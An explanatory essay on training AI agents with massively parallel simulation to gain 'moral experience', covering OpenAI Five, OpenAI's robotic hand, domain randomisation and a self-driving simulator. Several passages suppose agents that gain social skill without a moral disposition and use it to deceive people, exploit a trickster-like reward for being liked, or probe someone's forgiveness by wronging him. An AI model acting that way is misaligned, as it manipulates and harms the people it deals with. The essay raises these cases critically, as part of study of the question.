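# Fast Parallel Simulation as a Way to Give Artificial Agents Moral Experience

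## What compressed moral experience would be

Compressed moral experience is the idea that an artificial agent could gain, in days or weeks of computing, the practice in dealing with others that takes a person most of a lifetime. The agent would act in a very large number of simulated social situations, see the results of its actions, and adjust. The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and it has a strong record in games. Rusnak and Seals (2025) report in *EudAImonia*, an essay on virtue ethics and AI, that AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft, needed the equivalent of two hundred human years of play. OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota 2, played for the equivalent of thousands of years in ten months. It is much less clear whether the same method could produce an agent that is socially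 skilled, or one that treats people well.

### How simulated practice works

An agent is a system that acts, such as a game-playing program, a chatbot or a robot's controller. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A simulator is a program that stands in for the world. It takes the agent's action and returns the next situation, along with a number called the reward. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one run from start to reset, such as a single game or conversation. The reset returns the simulated world to its starting state, and only changes to the policy remain.

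The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and usually discounts the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward a thousand steps away counts for almost nothing. The designers therefore decide in advance how distant a consequence can be and still shape the policy. In a simulation of family life, that choice would determine whether neglect counts at all if its effects appear ten years later.

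A social situation also needs other people, and the simulator has to supply them. Whatever plays these people is called the partner model. The option that needs the fewest resources is self-play, which uses current or earlier copies of the learner. Designers can also write scripted characters, fit a model to records of human behaviour, or prompt a language model to play a part.

Large figures for simulated practice are given in experience-years, which are simulated time summed over all the copies running at once. If N copies each run s times faster than real time for a period T, the total experience is N × s × T, but each copy lives through only s × T. Suppose an agent in a simulation borrows money from a neighbour on the first of January and promises to repay it in December, and the designers have one day for training. They could run one copy at 365 times real speed (a serial speed-up),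 and by the end of the day it would have reached December and faced the neighbour. Or they could run 365 copies at ordinary speed (a parallel speed-up). That also produces one experience-year, but every copy lives through only the first of January, so none reaches the date when the debt is due.

The designers can work around this by starting some copies in December with the debt already owed. The learning algorithm can also join the fragments by estimating how much reward usually follows from each situation. Joining them works only to the extent that the description of the situation where one fragment ends and the next begins includes everything that matters, including what the neighbour heard in January and whether he believed it.

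### Why experience should matter to morality

The philosophical motive goes back to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* uses the term practical wisdom (*phronesis*) for the ability to deliberate well about what is good in human life and to act accordingly. He observes that young people become good geometers, yet "a young man of practical wisdom cannot be found". He explains that practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as general truths, and that people learn particulars through experience. For example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. A clever boy can master mathematics with little experience of life, in Aristotle's view, because its objects exist by abstraction.

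A modern version appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised 2026), which says that well-meaning adolescents often harm the people they want to help because they have little idea what their actions will do to those people. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, lists learning from experience among four attractions of virtue ethics for anyone building a moral machine, though he also cites a survey of more than fifty implementations in machine ethics, none of which had virtue ethics as its main focus. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic has stated the aim that its model Claude be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Anthropic pursues this aim partly by training on a written constitution. Aristotle would have wanted practice as well. He compares people who study virtue without exercising it to patients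 who listen attentively to the doctor and then do nothing he orders.

Nothing in Aristotle's explanation of what young people lack suggests that time matters apart from the particulars they encounter in it. He does write that "it is length of time that gives experience", which taken literally would rule out parallel training altogether. Elsewhere, he remarks that it makes no difference whether a student of ethics is young in years or youthful in character, since the defect lies in living as passion directs. That remark is about passion rather than inexperience, so it shows only that years are not enough.

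Moral experience may depend mainly on the number of particular cases an agent has met. This answer suits parallel simulation best, and research on expertise lends it some support. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, cite an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position, and they think experts in other fields must draw on a comparable store. But practice entrenches whatever is practised. Aristotle points out that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players, and that dealing with other people makes some of us just and others unjust. If an agent bargains through a million episodes with profit as the reward, the number of episodes doesn't show that it has practised fairness. Chess may also be too favourable an example, because its rules define it completely, which makes it more like geometry than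 like running a household.

The remaining answer is that the learner must have lived with the consequences. Rousse and Dreyfus describe a stage at which rules are no longer enough and learners have to decide for themselves how to read a situation, and so begin to feel responsible for the result. A cook who finished the hot dish too early regrets it when the guests sit down to cold pasta, and next time she notices the low burner. They maintain that only learners who stay emotionally involved in this way seem to progress further. Their evidence is mostly careful description of drivers, cooks, nurses and chess players, so it is only suggestive.

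"Living with the consequences" can mean that the learner finds out what followed from the act, or that what followed mattered to the learner. A simulator can provide the first if its episodes run long enough and its simulated people react as real ones would. Reward provides at least part of the second. In Rousse and Dreyfus's account, the joy of a success makes the cook more likely to think of the same approach again, and a reward has that effect on a policy whether or not anything is felt. Of the three answers, this one seems closest to the truth about morality, because so many of the relevant particulars are facts about what an act did to somebody, but it also requires the most from a simulator.

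### Berberich and Diepold on reality and simulation

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) work out what Aristotle's view implies for machines. They use "moral" in a functional sense, to describe behaviour, and leave aside whether a machine could be moral in any deeper sense. They argue that because practical wisdom concerns particulars, nobody can program it in as a set of general laws, and a machine has to learn it by interacting with its surroundings. They add that the experience "must come from reality itself, otherwise it is useless", which seems to rule out simulated practice.

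In that passage, Berberich and Diepold criticise the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people on one track to a single person on another. They object that it is wildly improbable and that it is static, so nobody acts, gets a reaction and acts again. They also object that it is presented as a moral problem, whereas in life people have to notice moral problems for themselves. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, for example, judging that one should offer her a seat is easier than noticing her in the first place. They also have a statistical reason for preferring reality. A policy trained in one setting may fail in another where the situations differ, a difference machine-learning researchers call distributional shift, and the surest way to keep the shift small is to train the machine where it will work.

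A few paragraphs later they concede that realistic simulation "might still be the best option" for training such machines without hurting anyone. A machine needs to meet many different situations in training, but the morally extreme ones, where a wrong move does grave harm, almost never occur. A machine that learned only in the real world would take a very long time to see enough of them. Staging them on purpose would be wrong because people would get hurt, and removing the danger would make them unrealistic and bring back distributional shift. Reinforcement learning adds another hazard because it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

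The two halves are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Most of Berberich and Diepold's objections to the trolley problem don't apply to a good simulator, which can respond to each action and place the moral situation within an ordinary bus ride without flagging it. In an earlier passage they ask only that a machine learn from "realistic data", and on that reading their demand for reality requires only that the data resemble reality closely.

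Berberich and Diepold's case for simulation is strongest for rare and terrible events, which are also the events with the fewest records of human behaviour. To simulate how a frightened crowd treats its weakest members, designers must already know in detail how frightened crowds behave. They can check a simulated bus ride against thousands of real ones but have very little to check a simulated catastrophe against, so simulation is most useful where its realism is hardest to confirm. Berberich and Diepold offer no experiment on this point, and argument alone will not settle how much realism is enough.

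### Good with people, or good to them

Social competence is the ability to do well with people one has not trained with, whatever one's aims. It differs from a moral disposition, which is a stable tendency to treat others well across situations, including when treating them badly would be to one's advantage. A skilled confidence trickster has social competence but no moral disposition. He reads strangers quickly, knows which small favour will win their trust, and can keep up a warm friendship for months before taking their money. It is also possible to have a moral disposition without social competence, as with a kind but clumsy adolescent who means well and makes things worse.

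Aristotle's word for what the trickster has is cleverness, the power to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself. He says it is admirable if the goal is noble and "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. He also distinguishes skill from virtue by comparing deliberate errors with unintended ones. A musician who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better musician than one who cannot help it, but a person who wrongs a friend on purpose is worse than one who does so by mistake.

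Virtue ethicists usually require more than a tendency to behave well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who deals honestly only because honesty is the best policy is not an honest person. Aristotle requires that the agent choose just acts for their own sake and from a firm character. Rusnak and Seals go further and define virtuous character by an inner experience that nobody can observe from outside. A behavioural definition leaves out motives and inner experience but keeps firmness of character, which can be tested. The test must include situations where cheating pays and looks safe, because a trickster and an honest friend behave alike until then. A simulation in which cheating never pays cannot distinguish them, however many episodes it runs. Rewarding agents for being liked cannot distinguish them either, and the trickster may well collect that reward faster.

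### The proposal in four premises

Put as an argument, the proposal to give artificial agents compressed moral experience needs four premises:

1. Simulation multiplies experience.
2. Agents can learn social skill from simulated others.
3. Agents can learn moral dispositions from the same experience.
4. What agents learn in this way carries over to real people.

Simulation increases the amount of experience an agent gets, but it may not increase the kind that matters. How well an agent learns social skills from simulated partners depends on how those partners are modeled, because an agent can become expert at dealing with copies of itself and still do very badly with a stranger. The premise that these skills carry over to real people also faces the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator is used outside it. Here the gap concerns how people behave, and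 there is no equivalent of the laws of mechanics to program into the simulator.

Another problem for the premise about moral dispositions is the source of the moral feedback. Berberich and Diepold name three sources: other people's reactions, the agent's reflection on its own past conduct, and the example of admirable people. In a simulator, the reactions come from the partner model, so if the simulated people never resent a subtle wrong, the agent gets no negative reaction for committing one. Reflection requires a standard for judging conduct. Examples have to come from actual humans, and Berberich and Diepold suggest collecting them from the public. They admit that the people recorded would not be consistently good, though they would probably behave better than usual because they would know someone was watching. Running a thousand times as many episodes repeats the same feedback, including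 its mistakes, without adding to any of these sources.

The premises can also fail separately, and some failures are worse than others. If agents learn no social skill from simulated others, they are useless. It is worse if they learn the skill and carry it over to real people but acquire no moral disposition, because they can then use several centuries of simulated practice to deceive people. Ten cases test the premises in turn, beginning with a video game in which the agent's partners and opponents were copies of itself.

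## OpenAI Five: thousands of years of play in ten months

OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that OpenAI trained between June 2018 and April 2019 to play the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five start in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the other team's base. Games last about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil. Its teammates and opponents in training were all copies of itself, so it learned almost entirely from simulated practice.

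### How the system gathered experience

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop that ran through several pools of machines. Rollout machines ran copies of the game on ordinary processors. At each step, a game sent about 16,000 numbers per hero, describing the current situation, to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs), which ran the policy network and sent back an action for each hero. All five heroes on a team used the same network, with an extra input for which hero it was controlling.

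After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, the rollout machine sent its record of play to a second pool of GPUs, the optimisers. Each optimiser used random samples from the records it had received to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network so that actions with better results become more likely. The pool, which had 1,536 GPUs at its largest, averaged these gradients and adjusted the network. After every 32 adjustments, the optimisers published a new version of the policy. The GPUs that chose actions fetched a new version about once a minute, usually in the middle of a game, so few games were played by a single version from start to finish.

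The latest policy played 80 per cent of its games against itself and 20 per cent against older versions. A policy that plays only against its latest version can forget how to handle styles of play that its recent versions have dropped. The system kept a score for each old version and lowered it whenever the learner won, so the learner more often faced the versions it still struggled to beat. (The developers of AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, used a league in which some agents trained specifically to beat certain others.) OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games and consistently used basic human strategies within several days.

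OpenAI Five learned very little from each piece of experience. In smaller test runs, Berner and colleagues found that using the same records two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using them eight times might prevent competent play. Records only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning considerably. A person can keep learning from one bad quarrel for years, but OpenAI Five used each half-minute of play about once, which is a large part of why it needed so much play.

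### The arithmetic of parallel experience

In June 2018 OpenAI reported that its agents were playing 180 years of Dota a day, on 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs. According to OpenAI (2019), they played about 45,000 years over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. That average fits the 180 days on which training advanced, since restarts and abandoned changes took up the rest of the ten months. Berner and colleagues estimate the computing at 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. The estimate covers only the optimisers, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Running the games and choosing the actions each cost about as much as the optimisers.

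OpenAI Five's training games ran at about half real time, so each took twice as long as it would have taken people. Berner and colleagues had found that at this speed the same machines could run slightly more than twice as many games, which raised the total amount of play. The "vastly accelerated rate" that Clayton described in *OpenAI bots played 180 years of Dota 2 a day* therefore came entirely from running games in parallel.

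OpenAI did not say how many games ran at once, but its published figures are enough for a rough estimate:

180 years × 365 = 65,700 days of play per day, or 65,700 times real time

65,700 ÷ 0.5 = 131,400 games running at once

65,700 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 45 minutes ≈ 2.1 million games per day

The second result is close to the 128,000 cores that OpenAI reported, or about one game per core. The match is approximate because the half-speed figure is for a later version of the system than the core count. On the same assumptions, the full 45,000 years come to about half a billion games. Each game took around an hour and a half to run and ended in a reset, so no hero ever met a teammate it had abandoned in an earlier game.

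Such totals also depend on what one counts. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) counted each of the five heroes separately and arrived at 900 years a day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, spoke of "100 human lifetimes" a day, but by a lifetime he meant the 12,000 to 20,000 hours that a person needs to turn professional at the game, which is much shorter than a human life.

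Adding copies also brought diminishing returns, at least early on. When Berner and colleagues used eight times as much data for each adjustment to the policy, it reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times sooner. The speedup seemed to grow as the agents improved, so 2.5 may be too low for later training.

### Why the method suited Dota

Dota is already a program, so OpenAI did not have to build a model of it. The rollout machines ran the same game that OG would play, so there was no sim-to-real gap in the rules. After Valve, the game's publisher, released a new version, OpenAI moved its training to that version eight days before the match. But the system could play only 17 of the full game's 117 heroes, and its human opponents had to accept that restriction and a ban on a few items.

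The agents also got feedback quickly. Even at half speed, a training game had a winner within about two hours, and the agents collected smaller rewards along the way for things such as gold, kills and damage to buildings. By the end of training, OpenAI had set the discount factor γ to give the agents a horizon of 14 minutes of game time, so a reward 45 minutes away counted for about 4 per cent of its full value. To test whether a longer horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and trained it further with horizons of six to twelve minutes, and it won more often. This is good evidence that parallel practice can teach an agent to accept a loss now for a gain some minutes later, but it isn't evidence about consequences that take years, because no Dota game contains them.

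Finally, the aim was to beat human opponents. In a two-sided, zero-sum game, a strategy that no opponent can beat is also safe against unfamiliar people, however oddly they play. Copies of the learner can therefore stand in for humans reasonably well, especially since OpenAI also varied the heroes' starting strengths and equipment from game to game.

OpenAI tested OpenAI Five against the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. Anyone could register to play, and 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of them and lost 42 games to 29 teams. Berner and colleagues counted as wins 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, which seems fair, since players usually quit when they are losing. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0 per cent.

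One team, though, beat the agents ten times in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, its players spread out across the map, avoided group fights, and used invisibility, which the agents handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched learning off for the event, so a trick that worked once kept working. An agent can have a very high win rate and still have a weakness that a determined opponent can exploit every time. In a game, that leads to a few defeats, but an agent that dealt with the public and had a comparable blind spot, say for one kind of lie, would repeatedly face the people who had discovered it.

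### Playing alongside humans

The same event had a cooperative mode, in which people and agents played on the same team. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) quotes OpenAI's count of 35,466 such games. OpenAI had never trained the agents with human teammates and was surprised by how well the mode worked. The commentator Sheever, who played in a demonstration match with two humans and three agents on each side, said of one agent, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". Another commentator, Blitz, had said a year earlier that the agents felt like "five selfless players".

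These remarks are the closest the OpenAI Five project comes to evidence that its agents treated people well, and they are weak evidence. OpenAI reported wins and losses for the competitive games but only the total number of cooperative ones. Nobody compared the agents with human teammates of equal skill or checked whether they adjusted to partners who played differently from them. A very skilled teammate will feel supportive whether or not it considers what its partner is trying to do.

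Still, the agents did give up their own heroes for others, and it is possible to say exactly why. A setting that OpenAI called team spirit determined how far the heroes on a team shared their rewards. In their appendix on reward, Berner and colleagues give the formula:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ (rho) is the reward that hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the average of the five heroes' rewards, τ (tau) is team spirit, and rᵢ is the reward that hero i was trained to increase. When τ is 0, each hero benefits only from what it earns itself, and when τ is 1, the five share everything equally.

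The formula fixes the price at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile. Suppose a hero gives up an amount c of its own reward so that a teammate gains b, and leave aside any effect on the enemy. A little algebra shows that the hero's final reward goes up only if

b/c > 5/τ − 4

When team spirit (τ) is 1, a hero is rewarded for a sacrifice if a teammate gains more than the hero loses. The teammate has to gain more than six times as much at τ = 0.5 and nearly thirteen times as much at τ = 0.3, and no gain is large enough at τ = 0. In OpenAI's table of rewards, a hero loses 1 point for dying and gains 0.006 for each unit of gold. If a hero dies so that a teammate can collect 200 gold, the hero loses 1 point and the teammate gains 1.2. That is enough at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.3 the teammate would have to collect more than 2,100 gold.

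OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the months of training. The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* mistakenly reported that it rose during each match. OpenAI started with a low value because a hero that shares every reward has trouble telling which of its own actions helped. In short test runs, the agents learned basic skills fastest with τ at or near 0. OpenAI also briefly tried drawing τ at random from four values for each game and letting the agents see the value, hoping for "some very selfless games and some very selfish games". It stopped because this did not seem to help them play better.

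The designers limited this sharing to teammates. They subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain. With full team spirit, a hero's reward was therefore its own team's average minus the enemy's. A hero that would die for any of its four teammates gained just as reliably from harm to the five enemy heroes. This is the right design for a contest, but it would be alarming as a moral outlook.

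People don't choose what makes them kind either, since much of it comes from their upbringing, and the agents kept their habits with human teammates when no one was computing rewards any more. This suggests that reward and a great deal of practice can produce a tendency to help that outlasts the training and extends to new partners. But the practice did not determine whom the agents would help or how much they would give up to do so. Had OpenAI left τ at 0 for all 45,000 years, the agents would presumably have become very experienced at looking after themselves. With full team spirit, a hero had nothing to gain by letting its team down, so that training never tested whether the agents would help when it was against their own interest, which is the test that matters for a moral disposition.

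### Brockman's "no barrier"

In the same Verge article of June 2018, Brockman said that if you can simulate a problem at large enough scale, "there's no barrier to what you can do with this". Results over the next ten months largely supported him. OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota tournament, in August 2018, but it beat the world champions after further training had brought its total computing to eight times the August level. Lawler and Lopatto report that Brockman made the same point in court in 2026, testifying about an earlier Dota agent that "there was no limit" to the gains from more processors.

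Even within Dota, however, scale had limits. Hand-written rules decided what the heroes bought, and Brockman acknowledged during the public test that such scripted parts were a weakness that "won't change with training". When OpenAI tried to widen the pool to 25 heroes, the new ones reached about the level of the top 5 per cent of players in several weeks, too slowly to reach professional standard before the final. OpenAI thought the problem solvable. More significantly, Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game and the code. It used about a fifth of the computing and won over 98 per cent of its games against the original, which had levelled off at a lower skill after ten months of changes to its rules and its network.

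While looking for a fault, a member of the team set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the altered agent beat the unaltered one in about 55 per cent of games. Berner and colleagues believe months of training had not produced this improvement because it raised the chance of winning but left the shaped reward, the total of points for gold, kills and the rest, about the same. If they are right, nothing in the training favoured the better version, and more games scored in the same way would not have changed that. The team could recognise the improvement because games of Dota have a winner. Someone who rewarded an agent for signs of kindness, such as thanks or smiles, would have no such result to check the signs against.

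The important part of Brockman's remark is its first half, "if you've got a simulation". In his team's paper, Berner and colleagues conjecture, more narrowly, that their methods can solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel. Borrowing from a neighbour or caring for a parent is not a contest of that kind, and nobody has a program that produces the neighbour's actual response as Dota produces the next frame.

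## OpenAI's robotic hand: practice in an inexact simulator

OpenAI Five played its matches in the same program it had trained in. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block and then to solve a Rubik's cube. This time the simulator only approximated the physical hand and objects, so the projects tested whether a policy can learn from a simulator that is wrong in many details.

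### Turning a block

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 joints, which 20 motors move by pulling on tendons. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the hand held a block on its palm and had to turn it to a target orientation. Each success brought a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row. In training, the policy received a reward for turning the block towards the target, plus 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the block.

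The policy collected about 100 years of experience in 50 hours, on 6,144 processor cores and 8 GPUs. Nakashima (2018), in *A robotic hand can juggle a cube*, reported that OpenAI paid Google $3,500 for the computing. That is two years of experience an hour, or about 17,500 times real time, and nearly three times real time per core. So the training probably combined a modest serial speed-up with a large parallel one, whereas the Dota games had run at half speed.

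All of this practice used MuJoCo, a program that computes how rigid bodies move and collide. The simulated hand differed from the real one in known ways. Its motors turned the joints directly instead of through tendons, which can go slack, and its fingertips did not deform when they touched the block. The simulator also left out the real hand's screw holes, which sometimes caught the edge of an object. As a result, the final policy did much worse on the real hand, reaching a median of 13 targets over ten trials, compared with typically all 50 in simulation.

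### Domain randomisation

Even that result depended on domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. Andrychowicz and colleagues went about it as follows:

1. They recorded a few minutes of movement on the real hand and adjusted 264 simulator settings until the simulated fingers moved in much the same way.
2. At the start of every episode they drew new values around the measured ones and kept them until the episode ended. The block's size varied by up to 5 per cent either way, friction by 30 per cent and masses by 50 per cent. The joints' damping (their resistance to movement) ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its usual value.
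3. They added crude versions of effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the tendons, delays of 80 milliseconds in some of the motors, and small random pushes on the block.
4. They added random errors to the positions of the fingertips and the block that the policy observed.

The team also withheld signals that it could not simulate. The policy never received readings from the hand's touch sensors, because those readings depend on air pressure and temperature as well as contact.

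A policy trained on so many versions of the hand could end up with cautious movements that work tolerably in all of them. OpenAI's policy could do better because its network had a memory, a set of numbers that it updated at each step. If a finger pushes and the block moves less than usual, the block is probably heavy or the surface sticky, and a different grip may work better. Keeping track of such evidence led to more reward, so training strengthened this behavior, although the policy never received the simulator's settings. On the real hand, the network no longer changed but the contents of its memory did, and the first few seconds of handling were enough to narrow down the properties of the real hand and block.

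Andrychowicz and colleagues checked this by trying to read the block's size from the policy's memory. After five seconds of handling, they could tell in 80 per cent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies without memory reached a median of only 3 or 3.5 targets on the real hand. Memory made no difference in the unvaried simulator, which fits the explanation, because there the policy had no varying properties to learn about.

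To see which variations mattered, they trained five policies and tried each one ten times on the same real hand:

| Variations used in training | Median targets reached | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| All except errors in observation | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| All except varied physics | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| All except the added effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| None | 0 | 0 and 6 |

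Ten trials is a small sample and the scores vary widely, but a fall from 13 to 0 is too large to attribute to chance.

The policy needed about 3 years of experience to learn the task in the plain simulator and about 100 years with everything varied. The extra 97 years or so were needed because the team did not know exactly what the real hand was like. The method also did not prepare the policy for differences the team had not thought to vary. With a ball instead of a block, the hand managed only a few turns in a row, perhaps because the simulator's settings for rolling had stayed fixed.

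### The Rubik's cube and automatic randomisation

The Rubik's cube was harder to simulate, and Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) calibrated their model of it only roughly in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A standard program worked out the moves, so the hand only had to carry them out. Training covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience in several months, using 64 GPUs and 920 32-core machines.

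The 2018 ranges, set by human judgement and repeated trials on the real robot, worked less well after the hand and the simulator changed. When Akkaya and colleagues then reran the 2018 policy, its median on the block task fell from 13 to 2. The policy trained only in simulation, but its success depended on designers who kept checking the simulator against reality.

Automatic domain randomisation sets the ranges during training instead. Each range starts as a single value, based on measurements of the real hand. Every so often the system fixes one setting, say friction, at the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual, and counts how many targets the policy reaches. It moves the edge outwards if the average over repeated tests is high enough, and back if it is too low. The policy therefore practises on about as much variety as it can handle. By the end, gravity in the simulator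 ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (Earth's is about 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

On the block task, a policy trained in this way for two weeks reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, compared with 1 for a policy trained equally long with the 2018 ranges. A policy with much longer training reached 42. The effect on vision was even larger. A network trained to estimate the cube's orientation from unvaried simulated images was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With varied images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

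The cube remained difficult. Solving a full scramble took 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, 43 steps in all. Using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy finished in two trials out of ten and got at least halfway in six. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. When OpenAI announced that the hand solved the cube 60 per cent of the time, it was including trials that got only halfway. OpenAI had solved the cube in simulation in July 2017, but took more than two further years to solve it with the real hand.

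Berberich and Diepold asked for training data that closely resemble reality. Results from the robotic hand suggest that, at least for physics, no single simulated world has to be realistic, as long as the real world falls within the range of variation. The policies trained under the widest range of conditions did best on the real hand, even though some of those conditions, such as gravity of 6 or 14 m/s², occur nowhere on Earth.

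### Robot simulation in 2025 and 2026

Engineers no longer need a large cluster for this kind of training, because current simulators compute the physics on the same GPU that does the learning. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots to walk in that time on one consumer graphics card. They varied friction, mass and delays, pushed the simulated robots every few seconds, and then ran the policies on two models of physical robot. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured up to 11.1 million simulation steps a second for a robot arm on a single card. At a hundredth of a second per step, that is nearly 13 years of simulated time an hour, compared with two years an hour for OpenAI on 6,144 cores. However, the newer figure covers only the physics, not the learning.

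Faster simulation has not closed the gap between simulators and reality. Zhang and colleagues also rolled a steel ball into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide, and repeated the collision in seven simulators using the measured weights and friction. In six of them, the cubes ended up 2.5 to 5.4 centimetres from their real positions on average, and in the seventh they were off by about two metres. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) raised the table under a robot's gripper by 6 millimetres, and a policy trained with domain randomisation then lifted the object in only 36.7 per cent of attempts. A springier gripper increased that to 63.3 per cent without retraining.

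### What it would take to randomise people

Domain randomisation suits physics because engineers already know the equations and are uncertain only about the values of terms such as mass, friction and damping. For the hand, there were a few hundred values, and a few minutes of recordings were enough to estimate them. Engineers can also check a range by measurement, for example by weighing the block. Tendons wear and parts break, but friction does not adapt to the learner's behaviour, so dropping the block does not make it more slippery on the next attempt.

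To do the same for people, designers would need a list of the differences between people that matter to the task, a rule that turns those differences into behaviour, and some measurement to show that real people fall inside the ranges. They might give the neighbour who lends money until December a patience between 0 and 1. Unlike a block's mass of 80 grams, a patience of 0.6 would not mean the same thing in every situation, since the same man may wait a year for his money but not five minutes for an apology. A questionnaire could rank his patience against other people's, but the designers might still not know what he will do when the debt falls due. His reaction may also depend on something missing from the list, such as an old quarrel between the two families.

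Widening the ranges of a simulator's parameters does not add effects that the simulator leaves out. Akkaya and colleagues concede that even in physics, automatic randomisation cannot vary an effect that nobody has modelled. They tried to compensate for such effects with random disturbances, partly by mixing the policy's commands with those of a randomly generated network. Random disturbances are a fair substitute for a screw hole, which jolts the block more or less by accident, but a poor one for resentment, which responds to something in particular that the agent did and may show only months later.

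The neighbour's trust is even harder to simulate, because the agent's own conduct changes it. OpenAI could keep friction fixed for a whole episode and let the policy infer its value. A simulator could let trust rise and fall, just as it lets the block move, but only if the designers knew the rules by which trust changes.

Even if the simulated people were realistic, the way such a policy learns about the person in front of it would raise a moral problem. The hand learns a block's weight by pushing it, which does no harm, but an agent might learn how forgiving someone is by wronging him a little. The agent would also tend to learn only what helps it earn reward. Akkaya and colleagues could predict the cube's size from the Rubik's cube policy's memory with over 80 per cent accuracy, but could predict its mass little better than chance. They suggest that mass mattered less to the task. By the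 same logic, an agent rewarded for obtaining loans would learn to recognise a generous neighbour but might never learn whether he could afford to lend.

These difficulties are smaller when people have few options. Designers of traffic simulators can randomise how drivers behave, because drivers mostly steer, brake and accelerate. Researchers who study simple cooperative games can vary the partners an agent trains with, because each player has only a few moves.

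## Self-driving policies trained on simulated traffic

Driving falls between turning a block and treating people well. Other drivers have their own destinations, so they act on aims of their own, as a block does not. They also differ from opponents in Dota, who gain whatever the learner loses. All drivers do better if they agree on who goes first, and they do this mostly by following conventions, some written in the traffic code and some local habits. Driving also suits simulation, because a program can detect collisions, the worst outcomes, by checking whether two rectangles overlap on a map.

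### Gigaflow: 9,500 years of driving without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result so far. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on one machine with eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each world. It generates 42 years of driving every hour. The training run took less than ten days and covered about 9,500 years of driving, or 1.6 billion kilometres. It cost less than $8,000, at under $5 per million kilometres.

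As with OpenAI Five, the speed came entirely from running many copies in parallel. The number of road users in a world varied evenly between 1 and 150, so about 2.9 million of them were on the move at any moment:

42 years × 8,760 hours ≈ 368,000 hours of driving per hour

368,000 ÷ 2,900,000 ≈ 0.13

Each simulated car therefore drove at roughly an eighth of real speed, and its episode ended after at most six simulated minutes.

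One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It received the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their destinations, and it learned without recordings of human driving. After about one year of experience, the cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing. In a test at a blockage where several lanes narrow to one, cars in the far lane sometimes merged after about 95 years, and every car got through every time after about 950 years. Merging three streams of traffic without lights took the full 9,500 years to master. The cars also began to take turns where lanes merge, as human drivers do, though nobody had programmed them to.

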